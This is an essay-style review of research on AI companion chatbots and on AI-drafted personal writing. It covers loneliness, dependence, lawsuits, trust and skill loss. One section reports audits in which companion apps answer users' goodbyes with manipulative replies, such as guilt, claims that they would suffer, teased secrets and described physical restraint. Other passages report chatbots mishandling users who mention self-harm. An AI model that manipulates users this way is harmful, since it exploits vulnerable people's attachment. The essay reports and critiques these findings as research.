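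De Freitas questions the comparison because the human pairs met briefly face to face before they began texting, and because it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A student can also become a friend, who knows other people and might invite you to things. This makes the comparison less fair as a test of conversation, but it is a real advantage of talking to people. Li (2025) calls the evidence initial in her thesis on the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*.

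Sam left students no lonelier than writing a journal did, and in a slightly better mood, so the trial doesn't show that it harmed anyone. But it left them lonelier than texting another student did. The chatbot probably makes the brother worse off if it replaces an hour of talking to people, but probably not if it replaces writing a diary. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, adds that university students have many chances to meet people, so companions might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

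*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. But every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

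Critics most often quote the finding that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so other factors could explain the link. For example, someone whose partner is away for the month may be lonelier and also have more time for ChatGPT. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about using it for an hour a night. The conditions the researchers did assign had small, mixed effects. People told to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

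### Wanting it more and liking it less

People can use something often without depending on it. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and in addiction the wanting can grow while the liking fades. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern in trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025).

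Researchers altered the internal workings of an open Meta model to produce five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a friendship. One group of 2,028 people talked to a randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

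After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was warm, but somewhat less warm than the version with the strongest effects.

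They also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month. For 23%, wanting had risen while liking had fallen, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. But if both measures had drifted at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in each of the four possible combinations. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, it was about one more for every 11.

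Four weeks with the warmer versions made no measurable difference to people's emotional health (an estimate of 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, did not change noticeably either. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation, while the politics group's was better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed chance to benefit people than a harm, though they did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation and four-week studies.

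The sadness rose for every version, including the cold ones, and mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily conversation. Students can feel sad at the end of a good evening class without being dependent on it. According to UBC's account of Li's trial, students who had been chatting with Sam were less likely to keep going afterwards than students who had been texting a person. So a few weeks of short conversations do not seem to make most people dependent. Even if nobody calls it an addiction, Kirk's result is still worrying, because people grew keener on something that they enjoyed less and that did them no measurable good.

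### What happens over a year

A friendship can take longer than a month to fade, but the longer studies can only observe what people choose to do. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 979 participants answered all four surveys, which were four months apart. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice on life decisions.

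The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months after that. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people again went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection.

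Chatbots may affect how isolated people feel without making them lose friends. Or the broader measure may change so little from one survey to the next that a small loss wouldn't show up in it. The link found with the single question might also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and ask readers not to draw strong conclusions. Folk told 404 Media, a technology news site, that he wouldn't call the pattern a "spiral", since something else in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

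Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tried to test whether AI companions displace people. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They propose that heavier use lowers well-being by leaving less time for people.

Their figures allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Users who were one standard deviation above average in how intensively they used the app spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.15 standard deviations of well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of the whole pathway:

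−0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.03

Zhang and colleagues report the effect as −0.02, because they rounded at a different stage. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th. The effect could be larger for a few people, but the typical loss would be hard to notice.

Zhang and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their claim that reduced contact with people mainly explained the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. After they accounted for time with people, a link of −0.06 remained. This was more than twice the size of the part explained by reduced contact, although it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something else may account for much of the association, if the association is real.

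The study also can't establish the direction of causation, because it measured time with people only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use that supposedly reduced it. Someone who stops seeing people because he has become depressed or moved to a new town may then spend more time on Character.AI, which would produce the same numbers. Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited. Those who returned had been less happy and had used the app less intensively than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this, but only using what they had measured.

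Surveys taken at a single point in time give mixed results. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 users into five groups, ranging from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. The more bonded groups felt much more cared for in that relationship but differed only weakly in loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human contacts, but those who depended on it emotionally were lonelier.

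These patterns fit the idea that companions help people who have little else and harm people who rely on them too much, but also the idea that lonelier people rely on them more. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* gives some support to both, based on three surveys of the same students. Students who felt supported by a chatbot in the second survey were less lonely in the third, but feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted loneliness.

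In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack". The comparison is a good one because AI companionship is most concerning when it replaces human contact, and much less so for someone who would have had none.

### Goodbyes that make it hard to leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and more often in long conversations. They then tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. In each of 200 trials per app, an OpenAI model posing as a user exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

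Two of the researchers judged 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps to be manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some companions claimed they would suffer if the user left, or hinted at a secret they would reveal if the user stayed. Others described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for well-being and run as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts.

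The audit can't show that anyone planned the apps' behavior. A model that has learned from romantic fiction may make a character grab someone's arm without any instruction from the company. Still, a company can read its own app's goodbye exchanges as easily as these researchers did, and it earns money when people stay.

The researchers tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who each talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative ones. After the ordinary goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion told them it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. When it pleaded that it existed only for the user, they sent 0.93.

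The statistical analysis pointed to curiosity as a reason people stayed after the hinted secret, and to anger as a reason for all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one user reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

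An extra minute and a half isn't much harm, even every night. In the last experiment, people said such goodbyes would make them more likely to give up the app and criticise it to others, and they minded coercive or needy language most. Customers might therefore push companies to drop clingy goodbyes while tolerating teasers, which keep them longest. None of these experiments measured whether manipulation makes people lonelier over months.

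The objection doesn't depend on that evidence, because manipulating someone can wrong them without leaving them worse off. It doesn't depend on chatbots being new either. If a human friend answered every goodbye with "I exist solely for you", people would advise you to see less of her, and they would say the same if chatbots had been around for centuries. When a program behaves this way instead of a person, the only difference is who is responsible.

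De Freitas thinks these tactics have a second effect, which he calls caregiving-system capture. A user who wants comfort from a companion can be persuaded that it also needs comfort from them, so leaving feels like both losing a friend and abandoning one. He predicts that people who feel responsible for a chatbot will withdraw more from other people than those who only enjoy it. Nobody has tested this prediction yet, but it gives researchers something more specific to measure than hours of use.

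### When the company changes the companion

People sometimes grieve when a companion changes. De Freitas describes a study he helped conduct of Reddit posts about Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 and OpenAI's replacement of an older ChatGPT model with GPT-5. Posts became more negative after both changes, but the Replika users expressed more sadness and wrote more often as though they had lost somebody. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

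The researchers also asked Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. The users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Only a pet ranked higher. They also felt closer to their companion than to a close friend. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship on the list.

People who post on Reddit after an update are likely to be among the most upset, and predicting that you would mourn a companion isn't the same as mourning it. But the attachment seems real, and losing the companion can leave someone worse off. That isn't a reason to think the attachment was bad while it lasted, because people who love their dogs also grieve. Unlike the loss of a dog, though, a single update can change many people's companions at once.

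Both sides can use this evidence. The risk that a company could take a companion away is a reason to hesitate before starting to use one, but people who have used one for years have a reason to want it kept as it is. These reasons are consistent. Even when companies remove a feature because it was harmful, they should consider existing users, who had no say in the decision. They could, for instance, warn them in advance or phase the change in.

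### Harm too rare for an average

The trials could all be right about typical users and still miss serious harm to a few. If a companion lowered the well-being of one user in a thousand by two standard deviations and didn't affect anyone else, average well-being would fall by 0.002 standard deviations. The trial by Kirk and colleagues was the most precise of those above, and its estimate of the effect of warmer models on emotional health had a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations, 25 times the size of that fall.

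Counting the worst outcomes directly would not help much in a study of this size. If none of its 2,028 participants came to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 700. Pew estimates that about ten million American adults use chatbots for companionship, and at that rate nearly 15,000 of them would be seriously harmed. Researchers also monitor participants for safety, while people in crisis outside a study may have nobody watching, so the study could understate the risk.

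There are also specific reasons to expect some severe cases. De Freitas cites audits which found that companion apps often respond inappropriately when users mention depression, anxiety or harming themselves. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything is also dangerous for someone whose beliefs are becoming delusional. But De Freitas also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These reports can't establish whether chatbots prevent more harm than they cause, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same people without one.

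Roughly 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Among ten million companion users, that would be about 1,400 deaths a year even if companions had no effect, and probably more, since lonely people are at higher risk. Some of those people will have talked to a chatbot in their last weeks. A user's death is therefore not evidence against the product by itself, and the content of the conversations matters much more. But if companions raised the rate by 5%, they would cause 70 more deaths a year, and no trial would detect the increase.

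### Lawsuits, company figures and children

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead in May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several similar ones. The settlement did not establish whether a chatbot caused her son's death.

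The parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. Both accounts could accurately describe parts of a very long conversation. The boy first used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for schoolwork, so rules that apply only to apps sold as companions would not cover cases like his.

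In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over a million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

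These numbers are large, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In a US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan during 2023. OpenAI's figure is weekly, so it is hard to compare with this yearly one. If the same users showed these signs every week, 0.15% of users would be affected over a year, and if different users did so each week, nearly 8% would be. The survey's figure lies between the two, so ChatGPT users could be at lower, equal or higher risk than other people. OpenAI's estimate does show that a great many people in danger are talking to ChatGPT, so how it answers them matters.

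Children are the hardest case to judge, because nearly all the evidence concerns adults. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents. In it, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% did so daily. A third had chosen a companion over a real person for a conversation about something important or serious. Some of them may otherwise have told a parent, and others nobody. The trials described above recruited adults or university students, so they don't show how five years of daily use affects someone who starts at 13.

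Lawmakers and companies have already acted. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. A California law that took effect in January 2026 has similar requirements. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the law also requires its chatbot to suggest a break at least every three hours, and the company must take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters.

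Reminders are a weak remedy for attachment, since most users already know that they are talking to software. Crisis procedures are easier to justify because they apply when the danger is greatest. Character.AI's ban went further and may have taken comfort away from some lonely teenagers. Still, a company can usually lift a ban later, while a teenager can't get back the years in which he might have learned to make friends. That makes a reasonable case for caution while researchers find out more, though the case weakens if nobody does the research.

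### Putting the four objections through the questions

Someone who fears displacement passes the reversal test, as the sister did, because she would welcome more time among people. Swapping the starting point doesn't weaken her case either. If students had always confided in chatbots and somebody then invented texting a classmate, Li's trial suggests they would do well to switch. Her objection also applies to other things that keep people apart, such as long working hours and evenings of television, which most people would agree can be bad for friendships. Her evidence of harm is weaker, because the year-long studies found small links and couldn't show what caused them. She has a good objection to replacing friends with a chatbot, but hardly any evidence against using one in an hour that would otherwise be empty.

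An objection to dependence is harder to state. If dependence means how much people would miss something, critics have to explain what is wrong with missing a chatbot, since few of them want us to miss our friends and dogs less. De Freitas and colleagues found that people do feel better for a while, which counts against the objection that chatbots never do users any good. We also accept other habits that bring a little relief every evening, such as drinking tea. A stronger objection is that a companion can leave people wanting it more while enjoying it less, and that the company that owns it profits from this and can change the companion at will. The evidence that people want it more while enjoying it less comes from one month of short conversations, during which their health didn't suffer. Critics can reasonably worry about heavy users over several years, but they don't yet have evidence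 that most users are at risk.

The objection that AI companions manipulate users passes every check except the one for measured harm, which it doesn't need to pass. Nobody thinks companies should manipulate lonely people as much as they do now. This objection is also the easiest of the four to act on, because Flourish already does without manipulative goodbyes and an inspector can check an app for them in an afternoon.

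Wanting fewer deaths is not status quo bias. The rate of severe harm from AI companions is unknown, but how much that matters depends on the remedy. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal child to keep secrets from his parents takes nothing away from other users, so lawmakers don't need to know how often it happens before they require it. Banning companions for adults would take a nightly comfort away from millions of people, so justifying a ban would require evidence that companions ruin more lives than they help.

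## Letting AI write for us

A letter drafted by AI affects its reader as well as its sender, whereas confiding in a chatbot mostly affects the person who does it. Some people object on the reader's behalf that the words are insincere or that the sender has misled the reader. Others worry that people who delegate their writing will forget how to write, or that everyone will end up sounding the same. Plato recorded an early version of the worry about lost skill, which was about writing itself.

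### What Plato's king got right

In the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who offers writing, his invention, to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will improve people's memories. The king answers that it will weaken them, because people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories. He also expects readers to seem wise while understanding little.

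In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory, and he was right, at least in a narrow sense. A guest in Xenophon's *Symposium*, from the same period, says he can recite the whole of the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*, which hardly anyone can do now. That doesn't mean writing harmed us, because anyone who wants the *Iliad* can take it off a shelf, and writing also preserves things few people could memorize, such as a tax register or a long mathematical proof. Losing a skill makes people worse off only if they lose more than they gain from whatever replaced it.

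The king's other worry fits AI better than it fitted books. In the experiment where people edited an AI version of their own political opinions, separate readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports that the odds of readers placing a writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as great for the AI-assisted paragraphs, though the writers had learned nothing. AI can also supply the words before the writer has had the thought, whereas a notebook stores a thought that somebody has already had. So the fact that the invention of writing turned out well is only mildly reassuring about AI.

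### Scribes, secretaries and greeting cards

People put their names to other people's words long before AI. Those who couldn't write paid a scribe, and managers signed letters their secretaries had written. In 1741 the novelist Samuel Richardson published a book of model letters for people who found it hard to write their own. Politicians still read out speeches by ghostwriters, and millions of people post greeting cards with somebody else's verse inside.

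Few people object to any of this, partly because the reader usually knows. A greeting card looks printed, and people don't expect a president to write every speech alone. It also matters which part of the work the sender hands over. The scribe's client decided what to say, and the scribe supplied the spelling. Spell-checkers do much the same, and readers seem to accept AI in that role too. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the sender had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar did not have these effects.

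People objected to secretly ghostwritten expressions of feeling long before computers existed. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), Christian wins Roxane's love with letters that Cyrano wrote for him. She falls in love with the writer of the letters, believing he is Christian. Someone who thinks Christian wronged her can object to a love letter secretly written by AI for the same reason, and that reason doesn't depend on AI being new.

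### Whether borrowed words can be sincere

A couple who promise "to have and to hold" didn't write those words, but their guests don't doubt their sincerity. People are sincere if they mean what they say. So a man who is stuck can also be sincere if he asks AI for a draft, finds in it what he wanted to say, and sends it.

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues with 3,935 British participants. People thought worse of someone who used AI for a love letter, an apology or wedding vows, and much less so for computer code or a schedule. They saw the sender as less caring and less trustworthy even when he had finished the letter himself, had a good reason for using AI and was open about it. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* mentions a newlywed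 who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner's vows came from ChatGPT. She might not have minded traditional vows, because people know the groom didn't write them.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested whether such reactions are plain dislike of AI by including unpleasant messages. In their second study, 280 people imagined receiving a message from John, who was helping to organise a neighbourhood event. He thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them, and half the messages carried a label saying that AI had helped to write them. On a seven-point scale of warmth, the label lowered John's rating from 5.6 to 4.8 when he thanked them and from 5.8 to 4.8 when he apologised. When he bragged or blamed them, the label made no significant difference, though his ratings were slightly higher with it.

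The label did not hurt John every time, as it should have if people simply disliked AI. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like, whether the message is kind or nasty. That seems right about warmth. But the label also lowered ratings of John's competence overall, so some of the reaction may be snobbery about needing help.

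More seriously, senders may not mean everything they send. In the political opinion study, people edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and their edits were mostly small. Readers rated the writers 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident based on these paragraphs than on the ones the writers had written themselves. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them look more extreme, but warning them that it might didn't change how often they edited or preferred the AI version.

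AI can also push people towards neutral positions. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among people who had AI write much of the text. These heavy users also said more often that the essay wasn't in their own voice. But they chose to rely on the chatbot, and people without strong views on money may be the most likely to do that.

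The two results are less contradictory than they look, because in the first study the AI worked from the writer's position and made it sound firmer, while in the second people could let it choose the position. Either way, a sender who doesn't read the draft carefully may put his name to a view he doesn't hold, just as he might if a careless secretary had written it.

### What a careful letter tells its reader

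A warm letter can also be worth less for reasons unrelated to its sender. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an action can reveal a person's hidden quality if the action is harder or less rewarding for people who lack that quality. Economists call such an action a signal. Spending an hour on a letter signals caring because people who don't care much rarely think a letter is worth an hour.

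Suppose 100 people knew a widow's husband. Fifty of them care about her a great deal and fifty only a little. When a careful letter takes an hour, 40 of the first fifty write one, and so do 5 of the others. Of the 45 careful letters she receives, 40 (89%) come from people who care a great deal. Now suppose AI can draft an equally careful letter in a minute, and 48 of the first fifty send one, along with 40 of the others. She receives 88 letters, of which 55% come from people who care a great deal. She already knew that about half of her husband's acquaintances cared that much, so she now learns almost nothing from a careful letter about how much its sender cares.

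Ten of those 88 people may still have spent the hour. Their letters look like the rest, so the widow has no reason to give them more than the same 55%. They did what they would have done before AI, but get much less credit because of other people's choices. Writing by hand on good paper won't help them for long, since anyone can copy out a draft in ten minutes.

Getting used to AI doesn't remove this loss and may even cause it, because the widow still reads each letter as if it had taken an hour to write until she suspects otherwise. The loss also doesn't depend on which practice came first. If AI had always drafted condolence letters and somebody then invented a way to prove that you had written your own, people who cared a great deal would want to use it.

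There are also gains. Eight more people who care a great deal have managed to write, and the widow may find 88 kind letters more comforting than 45. Letters can also prove things regardless of the effort they took. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that a good apology shows the offender understands what he did and whom it hurt. Similarly, a letter recalling how the husband once drove forty miles to return a borrowed ladder shows that its sender knew him, since AI could include the story only if the sender supplied it.

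### The signal in the job market

Employers have begun to give written applications less weight. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Before AI writing tools spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who tailored their proposals more were also more likely to finish the job successfully. After the tools spread, tailoring mattered far less to employers and no longer predicted success.

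Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total value of the market fell by only 1%, so the main effect was to move work from more able workers to cheaper ones.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs on the same site, which introduced a one-click AI letter writer in April 2023. Before the launch, a letter that matched the job more closely was more likely to get a reply from the employer. Afterwards, that link weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, although employers couldn't see which were which.

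The 36% discount is the best evidence that other people's use of AI harms honest writers, but it probably overstates the harm. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so some workers who ignored the site's tool may have been using ChatGPT. Cui and colleagues also found no change in overall hiring or wages over the five months they could observe. The discount was larger among employers who had hired on the site before (51%, against 28% for newcomers). Experienced employers knew what a good letter used to mean, which suggests they were responding more to lost information than to unease about a new tool.

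Employers relied more on workers' past reviews, and the link between reputation and replies grew by 22%. That is sensible, but it disadvantages talented beginners who have no reviews. Wojtowicz and DeDeo had predicted that making writing easier would hurt outsiders most, because people who already trust each other don't need the proof that effortful writing provided.

Suspicion of AI use also hurts people who write without it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes false accusations of AI use against an autistic professor and an autistic student. The student attributed the accusation to her naturally "formulaic" style. Writers can't easily protect themselves by changing how they write. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), some online reviewers take bad grammar as a sign that AI wrote a book, while frequent chatbot users had taken perfect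 grammar as a sign.

### Why senders keep quiet

Readers don't yet discount personal letters as they do job applications. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email and asked what they thought of its sender. People thought much worse of the sender if they were told that AI had written it than if they were told he had. People who were told nothing judged him as kindly as those told he had written it, although 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Even a reminder that AI might have written the email didn't make people as wary as they should have been.

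These readers were hypothetical recipients of invented emails, and the figures are nearly two years old. But they suggest that senders at first mislead readers who don't suspect AI, and that once readers do suspect it, people who write their own letters lose credit. A widow who still believes that 89% of her careful letters come from people who care a great deal, when only 55% do, could rely on the wrong friends.

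Readers can trust the wrong people in other ways too. In a game in the political opinion study, they chose how much of 20p to give a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They gave about 1.6p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The increase was 0.6p when AI had barely changed how the writer came across and 2.5p when AI had changed this a lot.

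Disclosure is the obvious remedy, but it lowers trust in honest senders. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, described in *The Transparency Dilemma*. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for marking, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked it, didn't prevent the drop. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the user. Since Zhu and Molnar's readers suspected nothing by default, a sender who cares only about his reputation will stay silent and hope nobody finds out.

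An AI label doesn't always make people rate writing lower. It didn't for short fiction in *Know Your Author* (2026), though the experiment used only two brief stories. Readers don't usually take a story as evidence of how its author feels about them, so they lose less by learning that AI wrote it.

Some of the penalty may come from dislike of novelty. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) found that Japanese readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, although Ober reports that frequent users still trusted disclosers less. The University of Arizona says it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. If it does, readers may have got over a prejudice, or they may have stopped expecting a letter to mean that someone took trouble over it, in which case the fading would be a sign that they had lost something.

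### What writers lose

The best-known study of skill loss is by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. In 2025 they recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. According to *PAUSE* (2026), ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of the effect lingered when they later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

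Most of these findings are what you would expect from people who did less of the work. A passenger's legs are less active than a cyclist's, but that doesn't mean the car has damaged them. Forgetting sentences you didn't write isn't a memory problem either. The lingering effect would be worrying, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in the session that tested it. In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading.

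Larger studies of students give more reason for concern. In a field experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, but when they all later sat an exam without AI, the students who had used it did 17% worse than those who had practised without a chatbot. Students with the hint-giving version did even better on the practice problems, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot.

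Because classes received the chatbots at random, the 17% difference is good evidence that AI that gives answers can hinder learning. The hint-giving version shows that this isn't inevitable, though it didn't improve exam results either. *PAUSE* also describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI can solve, and did worse on those problems in later supervised tests.

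*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that this could become a cycle in which students delegate, get worse at the task and then need to delegate more. The cycle is plausible but unproven, since a survey of students' habits can't show whether the delegation or the weaker skill came first. These studies also concern people who are still learning, so they don't show that a solicitor who has written letters for thirty years would lose the skill after five years of letting AI draft them.

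Some writing helps the writer even when they don't need it to learn or keep a skill. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) discusses gratitude letters, which psychologists ask people to write because reflecting on a kindness is good for them. An AI that asks "what did she do for you?" may help the writer reflect, but having it write the letter removes the reason for the exercise.

### Whether everyone will sound alike

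By 2024 researchers had found that ideas from AI improved individual short stories but made them more similar to one another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites that result and a later analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI left the core content the same but made the style more uniform.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI revision can change content too. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three small commercial models revise them using a human expert's comments to the students. The students' own revisions were modest and went in many directions. The models made bigger changes, and all three pushed the essays the same way, even when the instructions asked only for minimal edits. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready. A model asked to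 fix only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and still concluded that America wasn't ready.

Newer models may make fewer blunders like that, but AI makes people's writing more alike partly because of what users like. In the political opinion study, readers' impressions of the writers were more alike with AI on 22 of 29 measures, partly because AI helped weak writers most. It raised perceived confidence by 18 points out of 100 for those who had seemed least confident, and by fewer than 3 for those who already seemed confident. The researchers also built a version that cut the exaggeration of people's views by about half. Writers preferred it to their own paragraph 49% of the time, against 59% for the ordinary version, so companies have little reason to offer it.

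To apply the reversal test to the objection that AI makes writing too similar, we can ask whether more variety than we had before AI would be good. More variety in spelling wouldn't be, but most people would welcome more variety in arguments and ways of seeing a subject, so that part of the objection passes the test. It applies to writing as a whole rather than to any particular letter, because each writer may be better off with a clearer paragraph while everyone loses a little when a thousand paragraphs make the same three points.

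A fair reply to the worry that AI makes writing more uniform is that the old variety hurt some people. When writers used AI, the odds that readers would take them for native English speakers were about four times as high. An immigrant whose landlord has ignored her emails may be delighted to sound like everybody else.

### Four kinds of writing

People have always had others draft some of what they send, so the share of a text drafted by someone else can fall as well as rise, unlike time with a chatbot, which started at zero. Nakano and colleagues come close to measuring how readers react to that share. They showed 261 people texts that AI had written in full, then told them that AI had written some share between 0% and 100%. Opinions of the author fell as the stated share rose, most of all for letters to friends. Readers who approved of the help mostly did so when the share was under half.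 One reader objected to even 10% in an apology.

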